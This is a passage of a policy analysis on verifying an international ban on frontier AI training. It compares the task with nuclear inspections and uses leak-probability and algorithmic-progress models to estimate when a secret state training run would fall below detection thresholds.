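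Syria began its reactor at Al Kibar in about 2001, with North Korean help, and disguised it as a plain square building. American analysts had seen the building in satellite images but could not tell what it was until Israel obtained photographs from inside. Israel bombed it in September 2007. Even then, American intelligence was confident that the building was a reactor but had low confidence that it was part of a weapons program, because nobody had found a plant to extract the plutonium. The IAEA did not conclude until 2011 that it was very likely a reactor. A plain building with AI chips inside would pose the same problem, and would be harder to identify because its equipment also has ordinary uses.

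### Who finds a site and who confirms it

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) found that the strongest verification system for each kind of nuclear treaty has had no known major failure. Weaker, earlier systems did fail. The IAEA's original inspections, for example, focused on declared facilities and repeatedly missed undeclared ones. Still, none of the seven states that pursued nuclear weapons as non-nuclear members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty acquired them while a member.

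After Iraq, governments created the Additional Protocol, an agreement that lets inspectors ask to visit almost any location in a state that accepts it. Baker calls its ability to find secret weapons work nearly untested, because Iran is the only known state to have pursued a weapon while the protocol applied. A perfect record over so few attempts is weak evidence, since a system that caught cheaters only half the time would still have a one-in-eight chance of catching three out of three.

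Inspectors have a longer record at declared nuclear sites, where they check that all the material is accounted for. Baker found no case of a state trying to divert enough material for a bomb from a site under inspection. States that wanted to cheat built undeclared sites instead. A state that controls the supply of AI chips might instead hide training in a declared data center, because outsiders find it easier to look for an undeclared data center than to tell what a declared one is computing.

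According to Baker, the IAEA finds suspect sites mainly through tips from national intelligence agencies, and these tips appear irreplaceable. Findings confirmed by inspectors are then more credible than claims from a rival's spies. If the controlling state ran the inspections, foreign agencies could still produce tips, but no neutral body could confirm them.

The treaty also allows five recognized nuclear powers to keep their weapons and requires inspections only of the other members. The IAEA has therefore succeeded mostly by checking weaker states with help from the intelligence services of stronger ones. Checking a state that controls the supply of AI chips would require weaker states to inspect a stronger one.

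### Three inspections or seven

Even good instruments leave some doubt, and governments have to decide how much to accept. In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismometers could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so each side wanted a way to visit suspicious sites. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) recounts that the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year, while the United States asked for seven. Neither number came from a technical calculation. The talks failed, and the treaty the two countries signed later that year did not ban underground tests.

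Science could not settle how many inspections were enough. Suppose that 50 tremors a year were ambiguous and that one of them was a secret test. Inspectors who chose sites at random would have a 6% chance of visiting the right one with three inspections and a 14% chance with seven. Both chances are low, but either might have deterred a government that feared being caught, particularly if intelligence could narrow the list of sites.

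Technical doubts can also serve political ends. A nuclear explosion in a large underground cavity produces a weaker seismic signal. Opponents of a full test ban stressed how easily a cheater might exploit this, while supporters stressed how hard it would be to dig the cavity and hide the work. Daley expects a similar contest over AI, in which anyone who wants an agreement to fail can cite every imaginable way of evading it as proof that nobody can verify it.

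With a state that controls the chip supply, politics might push the other way. Governments that depended on it for chips or military protection would have a motive to accept weak assurances. They might call the inspections adequate to avoid a confrontation, and better sensors would not change that.

### People, years and leaks

Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, tried to put numbers on how long a group can keep a secret. The purpose was to test popular conspiracy theories, such as the claim that NASA faked the moon landings. Let N be the number of people who know the secret, p the chance that any one of them exposes it in a year, and t the number of years. The model has two steps:

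- φ = 1 − (1 − p)^N, the chance that at least one person exposes the secret in a year
- L = 1 − e^(−tφ), the chance of exposure within t years

To estimate p, the chance of exposure per person per year, Grimes used three American secrets and assumed that each had reached a 50% chance of exposure by the time it came out. They were PRISM, the NSA surveillance program that Edward Snowden revealed in 2013; the Tuskegee study, in which health officials withheld treatment from Black men with syphilis; and the FBI's use of unsound forensic evidence. PRISM gave the lowest estimate, about 4 in a million, and the FBI case gave the highest, about 245 in a million.

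For an AI program with 1,000 people over three years, the low rate gives:

- φ = 1 − (1 − 4.09×10^-6)^1000 ≈ 0.0041
- L = 1 − e^(−3 × 0.0041) ≈ 1.2%

The high rate gives:

- φ = 1 − (1 − 2.45×10^-4)^1000 ≈ 0.217
- L = 1 − e^(−3 × 0.217) ≈ 48%

So the same program is either very likely to stay secret or about as likely as not to be exposed, depending on which rate is used. The 1% per person assumed earlier for illustration is about 40 times the higher rate. The next table applies the model to other groups, including the Soviet program over the 14 years before Pasechnik defected.

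| Group | People | Years | Low rate | High rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small AI program | 50 | 3 | 0.06% | 3.6% |
| Larger AI program | 1,000 | 3 | 1.2% | 48% |
| Soviet program, all staff | 40,000 | 14 | 88% | Nearly 100% |
| Soviet program, if 0.7% had full clearance | 286 | 14 | 1.6% | 61% |

The Soviet rows differ so much because it is unclear who counts as knowing the secret. In *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, Hagen (2022) raises this among several objections to the model. Grimes counted all 30,000 NSA employees as knowing about PRISM, although far fewer probably did. He did this deliberately to make leaks look rare, so the low rate applies to whole institutions, not to the people who know. If only 300 employees had known, the rate would be 100 times higher, and the 1,000-person AI program would have a 63% chance of exposure.

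Most of Hagen's other objections imply instead that Grimes overestimated how readily secrets are exposed. Grimes used only secrets that had come out, so the sample leaves out groups that never leaked. The three cases also differ greatly from one another. And the model assumes that a single leak is enough to expose a secret, but people often ignore leaks. Several insiders had described NSA surveillance before Snowden, but he was the one who brought documents. A lone engineer who reported a secret training run might also struggle to be believed.

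The mathematics has problems too. In a comment on the journal's website, *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section*, nmrqip (2016) pointed out that Grimes had mishandled groups that shrink over time. Grimes accepted the point, which does not affect groups of constant size like those above. Another reader objected that nobody could derive a general leak rate from three cases, one of which had a rate some 60 times higher than the others. The formula also gives even a secret known to millions of people a 37% chance of surviving its first year, because φ can't exceed 1.

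*Can You Keep a Secret?* (Ross 2022) adds that arguments of this kind cannot rule out a small group that never needs new members. Grimes largely agrees, and suggests that secrets last more because few people know them than because those people are unusually loyal. The model is therefore most useful for comparing programs. It gives good reason to think that a secret shared by 50 people is much less likely to leak than one shared by 1,000, but not to put a figure on either risk.

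The historical cases are also biased toward exposed secrets, because the first table includes only programs that somebody found. If another five of similar size stayed hidden, outsiders found only half of the total, and nobody knows how many did. The bias may be smaller for nuclear weapons, because states usually test or announce a finished arsenal eventually, while a state with a secret AI model would never have to do either.

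### How an AI program would differ

*Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* describes a hypothetical team of very few scientists, which would be closer in size to the 50-person row in the table than to the Soviet institutes. Electricians, technicians and guards would still work at the site, but they might know only that it was a data center, much as most Vector employees had no official knowledge of the weapons.

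This makes human sources less promising than they were in the past. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* considers whistleblower programs and staff interviews likely to be effective, and notes their strong precedent. But none of the five historical programs came to light through a protected channel for complaints. Pasechnik had to leave the country, Fuchs and Hall spied for a foreign power, and inspectors questioned Iraq's scientists only after Iraq had lost a war. A state that controls the chip supply would probably not give its staff a safe way to report it to foreigners, so other governments would need to offer asylum or recruit agents.

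Recruiting agents takes time, and a secret training program may not leave much. All the programs in the first table lasted for years, while a training run may take 100 days. If the state already had the chips and buildings, outsiders might need a source in place before the program began.

A trained model would also be easier to keep than a reactor. Syria lost its reactor when Israel destroyed Al Kibar. A model is a file, and one with a trillion numbers at one byte each would fit on a one-terabyte portable drive. Destroying the data center would not destroy copies kept elsewhere. Daley points out that a detection system "provides information, not a warning" if it detects a run only after someone has trained and copied the model.

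Being able to copy a model would help spies as well. A state can deny a defector's story, as Gorbachev did, but other governments could test a stolen model themselves. They would still have to show where it came from, and they might prefer to use it rather than expose the program. When Soviet agents sent home the design of the atomic bomb, Moscow used it to build its own instead of exposing the Manhattan Project.

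AI may also help those looking for secret programs. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (Allison and Herzog, 2025) describes how intelligence agencies use pattern-recognition software to find illicit purchases in trade, financial and shipping records. The organization that monitors nuclear tests uses machine learning to distinguish explosions from earthquakes, the problem behind the 1963 dispute. Similar software could help analysts search for unusual purchases of cooling equipment or compare thousands of satellite images of industrial sites.

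AI also helps states hide nuclear programs. Allison and Herzog use an index that equals the ability to conceal a secret nuclear program minus the ability to detect one. They start detection at 50 and concealment at 20. These values are not measurements, but reflect their view that detection is ahead today. In their scenarios, concealment improves steadily with commercial AI, while detection improves in jumps, as it did when the discovery of Iraq's program led to the Additional Protocol. If detection usually catches up only after a crisis, it may be weakest when a new kind of program first appears.

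A ban on frontier training would make the contest between the controlling state and outside investigators more uneven. The state could use its secret model to look for gaps in how it hides the program or to watch its staff for signs of a leak, while outsiders would have to search with models that existed before the ban. Those models might still be good enough to sort satellite images and shipping records, because a better model would not make the state's buildings smaller or remove entries from a foreign supplier's books.

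## How falling compute requirements change the chance of detection

Better training methods keep shrinking training runs toward sizes that search methods can't detect. With the methods of 2026, training a model like GPT-6 Astra takes about 290,000 H100s and 440 MW. If researchers learn to reach the same capability with less compute, a program that would stand out in satellite images today could later fit into an ordinary industrial building.

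### A run that shrinks every year

Let P₀ be the power that a given capability needs today. Suppose that methods improve g-fold a year, so that a year from now the same capability takes 1/g of the FLOP. Suppose also that new chips do h times more work per watt each year. After t years, the run needs

P(t) = P₀ ÷ (g × h)^t

With g = 3 and h = 1.34, a 440 MW run shrinks over three years to:

- New methods and new chips: 440 ÷ (3 × 1.34)^3 ≈ 7 MW
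- New methods on the old chips: 440 ÷ 3^3 ≈ 16 MW

A smuggler who can't get new chips would need 16 MW. A state that controls the chip supply can take new ones from the factory, so 7 MW is the better estimate of the power it would need.

| Years from now | H100s for 100 days | Power on old chips | Power on new chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 290,000 | 440 MW | 440 MW |
| 1 | 97,000 | 147 MW | 109 MW |
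| 2 | 32,000 | 49 MW | 27 MW |
| 3 | 10,700 | 16 MW | 7 MW |
| 4 | 3,600 | 5 MW | 1.7 MW |
| 5 | 1,200 | 1.8 MW | 0.4 MW |

After three years, the run needs barely more than 10,000 H100s. Scher and colleagues consider satellites and power monitoring very useful at that size and above. After five years, the run needs close to 1,000, and at that size they no longer count on power monitoring.

Suppose outsiders could find any site above 10 MW. That is optimistic, since the Federation of American Scientists considers satellite images most useful above 50 to 100 MW. On new chips, the run would drop below the threshold after

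t = ln(P₀ ÷ 10) ÷ ln(g × h) = ln 44 ÷ ln 4.02 ≈ 2.7 years

On old chips, the power needed for the training run would take 3.4 years to fall below the 10 MW threshold at which outsiders could detect it. Because the decline is exponential, better sensors that halved the threshold to 5 MW would delay this by only six months.

Detecting the run by counting chips gets harder at the same pace. After three years, the run needs 10,700 H100s, which is 0.05% of the 22 million that existed at the end of 2025. To notice that many missing, outsiders would need a count with a standard error of about 3,200 chips.

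Fixed legal limits also become less effective. If compute requirements fall threefold each year (g = 3), the draft treaty's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP would have to drop to 3.7×10^22 FLOP after three years to keep barring the same capability. The limit for an unregistered cluster would have to drop from 16 H100s to less than one. If that limit stayed at 16 H100s, then after about nine years a cluster of that size could train a model like GPT-6 Astra in 100 days.

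Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten that once university-grade hardware can train a dangerous AI, any deal between rivals would have to rely on trust, because anyone could hide a few scattered supercomputers. He expects this to happen within a few decades, and thinks that preventing it altogether might take authoritarian measures or a general economic slowdown.

### How fast the methods improve

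The standard historical estimate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which fitted a formula to test results for 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. In the formula, a model's errors depend on its size, the amount of training data and the date. The compute needed for a fixed score halved about every eight months, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. That is a g of 2.8, which other researchers usually round to 3.

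Ho and colleagues studied only pre-training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text. Developers have since gained a lot from post-training, the later stage that teaches a model to reason through problems and use tools. Estimates that include some of those gains are higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which puts many tests on one scale, gives an estimate of about 6.

Aaron Scher, a co-author of the draft treaty, estimated a still faster decline in *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* (2025). For each level of capability, Scher recorded the least training compute that any model had used to reach it and measured how fast that minimum fell between 2023 and 2025. The median decline across levels was 16-fold a year, and a weighted average was about 60-fold. As a check, Scher compared two Chinese models released seven and a half months apart. The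 newer one outperformed the older with about a tenth of the compute, equivalent to a 40-fold decline a year.

A reader objected that the results for individual levels ranged from a 2-fold to a 30,000-fold fall a year, which was too wide for the method to be reliable. Developers also tune newer models to do well on tests, and reasoning models use more of their compute after training, which makes their training appear to need less. Still, the same reader forecast that the compute needed to match one leading Chinese model would fall about 13-fold in a year. Scher settled on a 20-fold fall a year, with an 80% interval of 2-fold to 200-fold.

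Anson Ho, the 2024 study's first author, reviewed the field in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* in February 2026. His best guess is a factor of 10, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. He thinks the evidence is poor. Developers rarely publish their training compute, and tests become too easy within a few years. The statistical models also tend to assume that all developers have equally good methods at any given time, which is false and could bias the estimates in either direction.

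Two experimental studies suggest that compute requirements are falling more slowly. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with the public methods and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025, using up to 10^19 FLOP. They found that compute requirements fell only 1.57-fold a year. Over the period, better data gave a 12-fold gain and better model designs gave a 3.7-fold gain. Patel and Han expect many improvements to matter more at larger scales than they could test.

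*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tested that idea by comparing the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM. The transformer's advantage grew with scale. It needed about an eighth of the LSTM's compute to reach an easy target and about a thirtieth to reach a harder one. By extrapolation, switching from LSTMs to early transformers would cut the compute needed by a factor of 352 at 1.3×10^22 FLOP, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023. Most of the other improvements tested saved less than half of the compute, whatever the scale.

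Gundlach and colleagues estimate that all the improvements together produced a 3,360-fold gain from 2012 to 2023 for developers whose budgets kept up with that trend, or 2.1-fold a year. At 10^16 FLOP, the gain could be as little as 20-fold over the same period, or about 1.3-fold a year.

| Estimate | g | Years until the run needs 10 MW, new chips | Same, old chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han, small models | 1.57 | 5.1 | 8.4 |
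| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1 | 3.7 | 5.1 |
| Ho and colleagues | 3 | 2.7 | 3.4 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6 | 1.8 | 2.1 |
| Epoch AI, Anson Ho's best guess | 10 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| Scher | 20 | 1.2 | 1.3 |

Even the slowest of these rates would take the run below 10 MW within a decade. But these are past rates, and the work on scale gives a reason to doubt that they will continue. Most of the gain at large scale came from switching to transformers and balancing model size and data better. Every frontier developer has already made both changes, so they can't shrink GPT-6 Astra's run any further. Gundlach and colleagues show that the measured gain also depends heavily on the starting point. A series of ever larger modern models appears to gain 63% in efficiency every year when compared with an LSTM, but has a constant twofold advantage when compared with an ordinary transformer.

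A new method that worked best at large scale would greatly help a secret program trying to train a large model like GPT-6 Astra, but someone would have to discover the method first.

The case for slower progress also has weaknesses. Gundlach and colleagues ran experiments with less than 10^18 FLOP and extrapolated to budgets more than 10,000 times larger. They also left out post-training. Ho adds that models improved over the past year without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data than by scale. A g of 2 to 10 seems reasonable for the recent past, and outsiders planning a search should probably not assume the low end.

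### Why the price of AI is a different number

*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) found that the cost of reaching a given test score falls about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a set of PhD-level science questions for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, another OpenAI model matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

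The 13-fold annual fall is in the price of running a finished model, so using it as g would be a mistake. With g = 13, the formula would shrink the 440 MW run to 0.2 MW in three years, even on old chips. The price also reflects cheaper hardware, which the formula already counts through h, and the seller's profit or loss. Roodman and Bye find that prices fall 75-fold a year when a level of performance is new and 4.7-fold a year two years later, possibly because companies can charge a premium until competitors catch up.

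The cost of running a model, and with it the price per question, can even fall while training compute rises. A developer can train a small model for much longer than would be efficient, because a small model is cheaper to run. Patel and Han say that frontier developers do this on a large scale.

*The Price of Progress* (2025) separates some of these effects. It finds that the price of a given level of performance falls 5- to 10-fold a year at the frontier. When it counts only open models, to limit the effect of competition, and removes the fall in hardware prices, it attributes a fall of about 3-fold a year to better methods. That figure is still for running models, but it is far below 13.

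### Matching an old model or building a better one

The fastest estimates of g measure catch-up, meaning how soon developers can match an existing model with less compute. Catching up is easier than leading because followers know the goal is achievable and can use distillation to learn from a better model. In an early example that Ho describes, a distilled model kept 97% of the original's ability and took 3% of the compute to train.

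Distillation would matter less to a controlling state than those numbers suggest. Under the draft treaty, models already released would stay in use, so the state wouldn't need to recreate them in secret. It would gain an advantage only from a model better than any of them, and distillation alone can't produce one. The formula may therefore need to start from a larger run than GPT-6 Astra's. If the state wanted the equivalent of ten times as much training compute, P₀ would be 4,400 MW. At g = 3 on new chips, the power needed for that run would drop below 10 MW after 4.4 years instead of 2.7.

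If the program could not copy the better methods, it would have to run its own experiments to develop them, which would add to its power use. Suppose these experiments used three times as much compute as the final run over the same 100 days. The program would then draw four times as much power as the final run alone. At g = 3 on new chips, its power draw would fall below 10 MW about a year later (ln 4 ÷ ln 4.02).

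Small experiments may not be enough to develop better algorithms. A survey by researchers at the University of Chicago, described in Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, found that the largest past advances took a lot of compute to develop and validate. Ho quotes Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". A method that looks useless in a small test might also turn out to be excellent in a large one, and a program with few chips would miss it.

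A ban would therefore slow research for everyone, including the program. Gundlach and colleagues think that limits on compute, including regulatory ones, could slow the improvement of methods substantially. One participant in the AI Futures Project's discussion wanted to rely on this effect by restricting the supply of chips while research continued. The participant judged, without a calculation, that this could delay superintelligence by 15 to 30 years in many cases. The power needed for a 440 MW run on old chips would take 15 years to fall to 10 MW only if g averaged about 1.29, which is close to the slow rate that Gundlach and colleagues found for small models.

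However, a ban on large runs would not affect some kinds of research. Patel and Han could tell good datasets from bad ones even though their largest runs used only a thousandth of the 10^22 FLOP at which the draft treaty starts to require approval. They report AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt's suggestion that automated researchers could do this sort of trial and error. A state that controls the chip supply might have many such researchers. But in a July 2026 report listed in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, Phil Trammell argues that even millions of them might be held back by the difficulty of dividing up the work and recombining the results.

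Gains from data may also run out. Most of the datasets Patel and Han tested were selections from the same collection of web pages, and there is a limit to how much filtering can improve a fixed collection.

While developers publish their methods, other governments can estimate g and work out how small a site to look for. If the controlling state classified the research, those governments would have to guess g, and the size of the site depends heavily on it. Three years into a ban, the run would draw 48 MW on old chips if g had been 2.1, but less than half a megawatt if it had been 10.

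### The footprint of a finished model

A program that has become too small to find during training might become visible again when it runs the model, because running many copies also takes chips and power. Suppose a state wants 100,000 copies to work as researchers, each producing 100 tokens a second. If an H100 can produce 1,000 tokens a second across all the copies it runs, the state would need 10,000 H100s and 15 MW, about as much as training the model on old chips would take after three years of progress. A million copies would need 150 MW.

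The extra power would also stay visible for longer, because training ends after 100 days but a state that wanted a lasting advantage would run the copies for years. But the copies can work in separate buildings without the fast connections that training needs, so the state could spread them over many small sites. At a declared data center, they would look like the ordinary work of answering users, and a power meter would detect no training pulse. The extra power would therefore help outsiders mostly if they could count the chips or check the workloads.

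Running a model also gets more efficient. If better methods cut the requirement 3-fold a year, the rate in *The Price of Progress*, running a million copies would take about 6 MW after three years. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that the best open models that fit on a single consumer graphics chip trail the frontier by a year or less.

Hardware matters more than the FLOP figures suggest. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its computing power grew only 2.6-fold. The capacity measure accounts for memory and the links between chips. A smuggler with a fixed stock of old chips would miss these gains, but a state that controls the chip supply could choose the newest hardware for its own program.

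How many copies of the AI a state needs also depends on its purpose. Automating AI research or running a large part of its economy in secret would take a great many. A few hundred might be enough to help with a few hard problems, such as finding flaws in a rival's computer systems, and their power use would not stand out in a large office building.

### A moving frontier and a frozen one

Better methods help everyone who can use them, including those with the most chips. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes two effects. The access effect lets more developers reach a given capability as the compute needed for it falls. The performance effect lets each developer do more with the compute it already has, so the developers with the most compute usually reach new capabilities first.

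At g = 3, the access effect would let the owner of 10,700 H100s train a model like GPT-6 Astra three years from now. By then, the owner of 290,000 H100s could train a model that would take 2.7×10^28 FLOP with today's methods. The larger developer would still have 27 times as much compute as the smaller one, and would still be ahead.

Whether a small secret program can overtake the large lawful developers therefore depends on what those developers are allowed to do. Suppose the program has 6,700 H100s, which draw 10 MW, and never adds more. In the first scenario, licensed developers keep training and double their compute each year, which is slower than the fivefold growth of recent years. In the second, a ban stops them all at the level of GPT-6 Astra. The table compares the compute behind the best secret and lawful models in each scenario, after adjusting for improvements in training methods.

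| Years from now | Licensed AI advances | All frontier training banned, g = 3 | All frontier training banned, g = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.3% | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| 3 | 0.3% | 61% | 8% |
| 5 | 0.07% | 5.5 times | 17% |
| 10 | 0.002% | 1,300 times | 1.3 times |

In the licensed world, the program falls further behind every year. Faster progress in methods doesn't help it, because its competitors use the same methods on far more chips. In the banned world, the program overtakes the best lawful model after 3.4 years at g = 3, or after about nine years if the ban cuts g to 1.5. The ban forbids lawful developers to use the performance effect, so only a violator benefits from it.

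A ban that slows research postpones the danger, perhaps long enough for other solutions, but does not remove it. The outcome depends on whether the ban and the search for violations last longer than the program needs to catch up. At g = 1.2, the same program would need 21 years, and its chips would probably wear out first unless the state replaced them.

The licensed world is also less safe than the percentages make it look. If methods improve 3-fold a year and licensed compute doubles, lawful developers gain the equivalent of six times as much compute each year. Measured by their rate of progress, the secret program starts about two years behind and is about four years behind after five years. A model four years behind would not give its owner a lead, but it could still be dangerous if AI had by then become able to design weapons.

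Even a plan that lets AI advance may include a pause. Plan A, which deliberately slows the improvement of methods, raises its ceiling on AI capability until the mid-2030s and then holds it at about the level of top human experts for roughly ten years. During that pause, a secret program would gain on the lawful developers, as it would under a ban. But it would have further to go to catch up, and the lawful developers would have large numbers of expert-level AI systems to defend themselves with.

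A controlling state also has more reason to delay a secret program under a ban than under licensing, where waiting means falling further behind. Under a ban, it loses little by waiting, and the training run it plans needs less compute each year. Suppose outsiders have a 60% chance of finding a year-long program of today's size, and that the chance halves with each year of better methods. They would then have only a 7.5% chance of finding a program that began three years into the ban. Even if they had searched thoroughly for those three years and found nothing, they would have learned very little about whether a program was running in the fourth.
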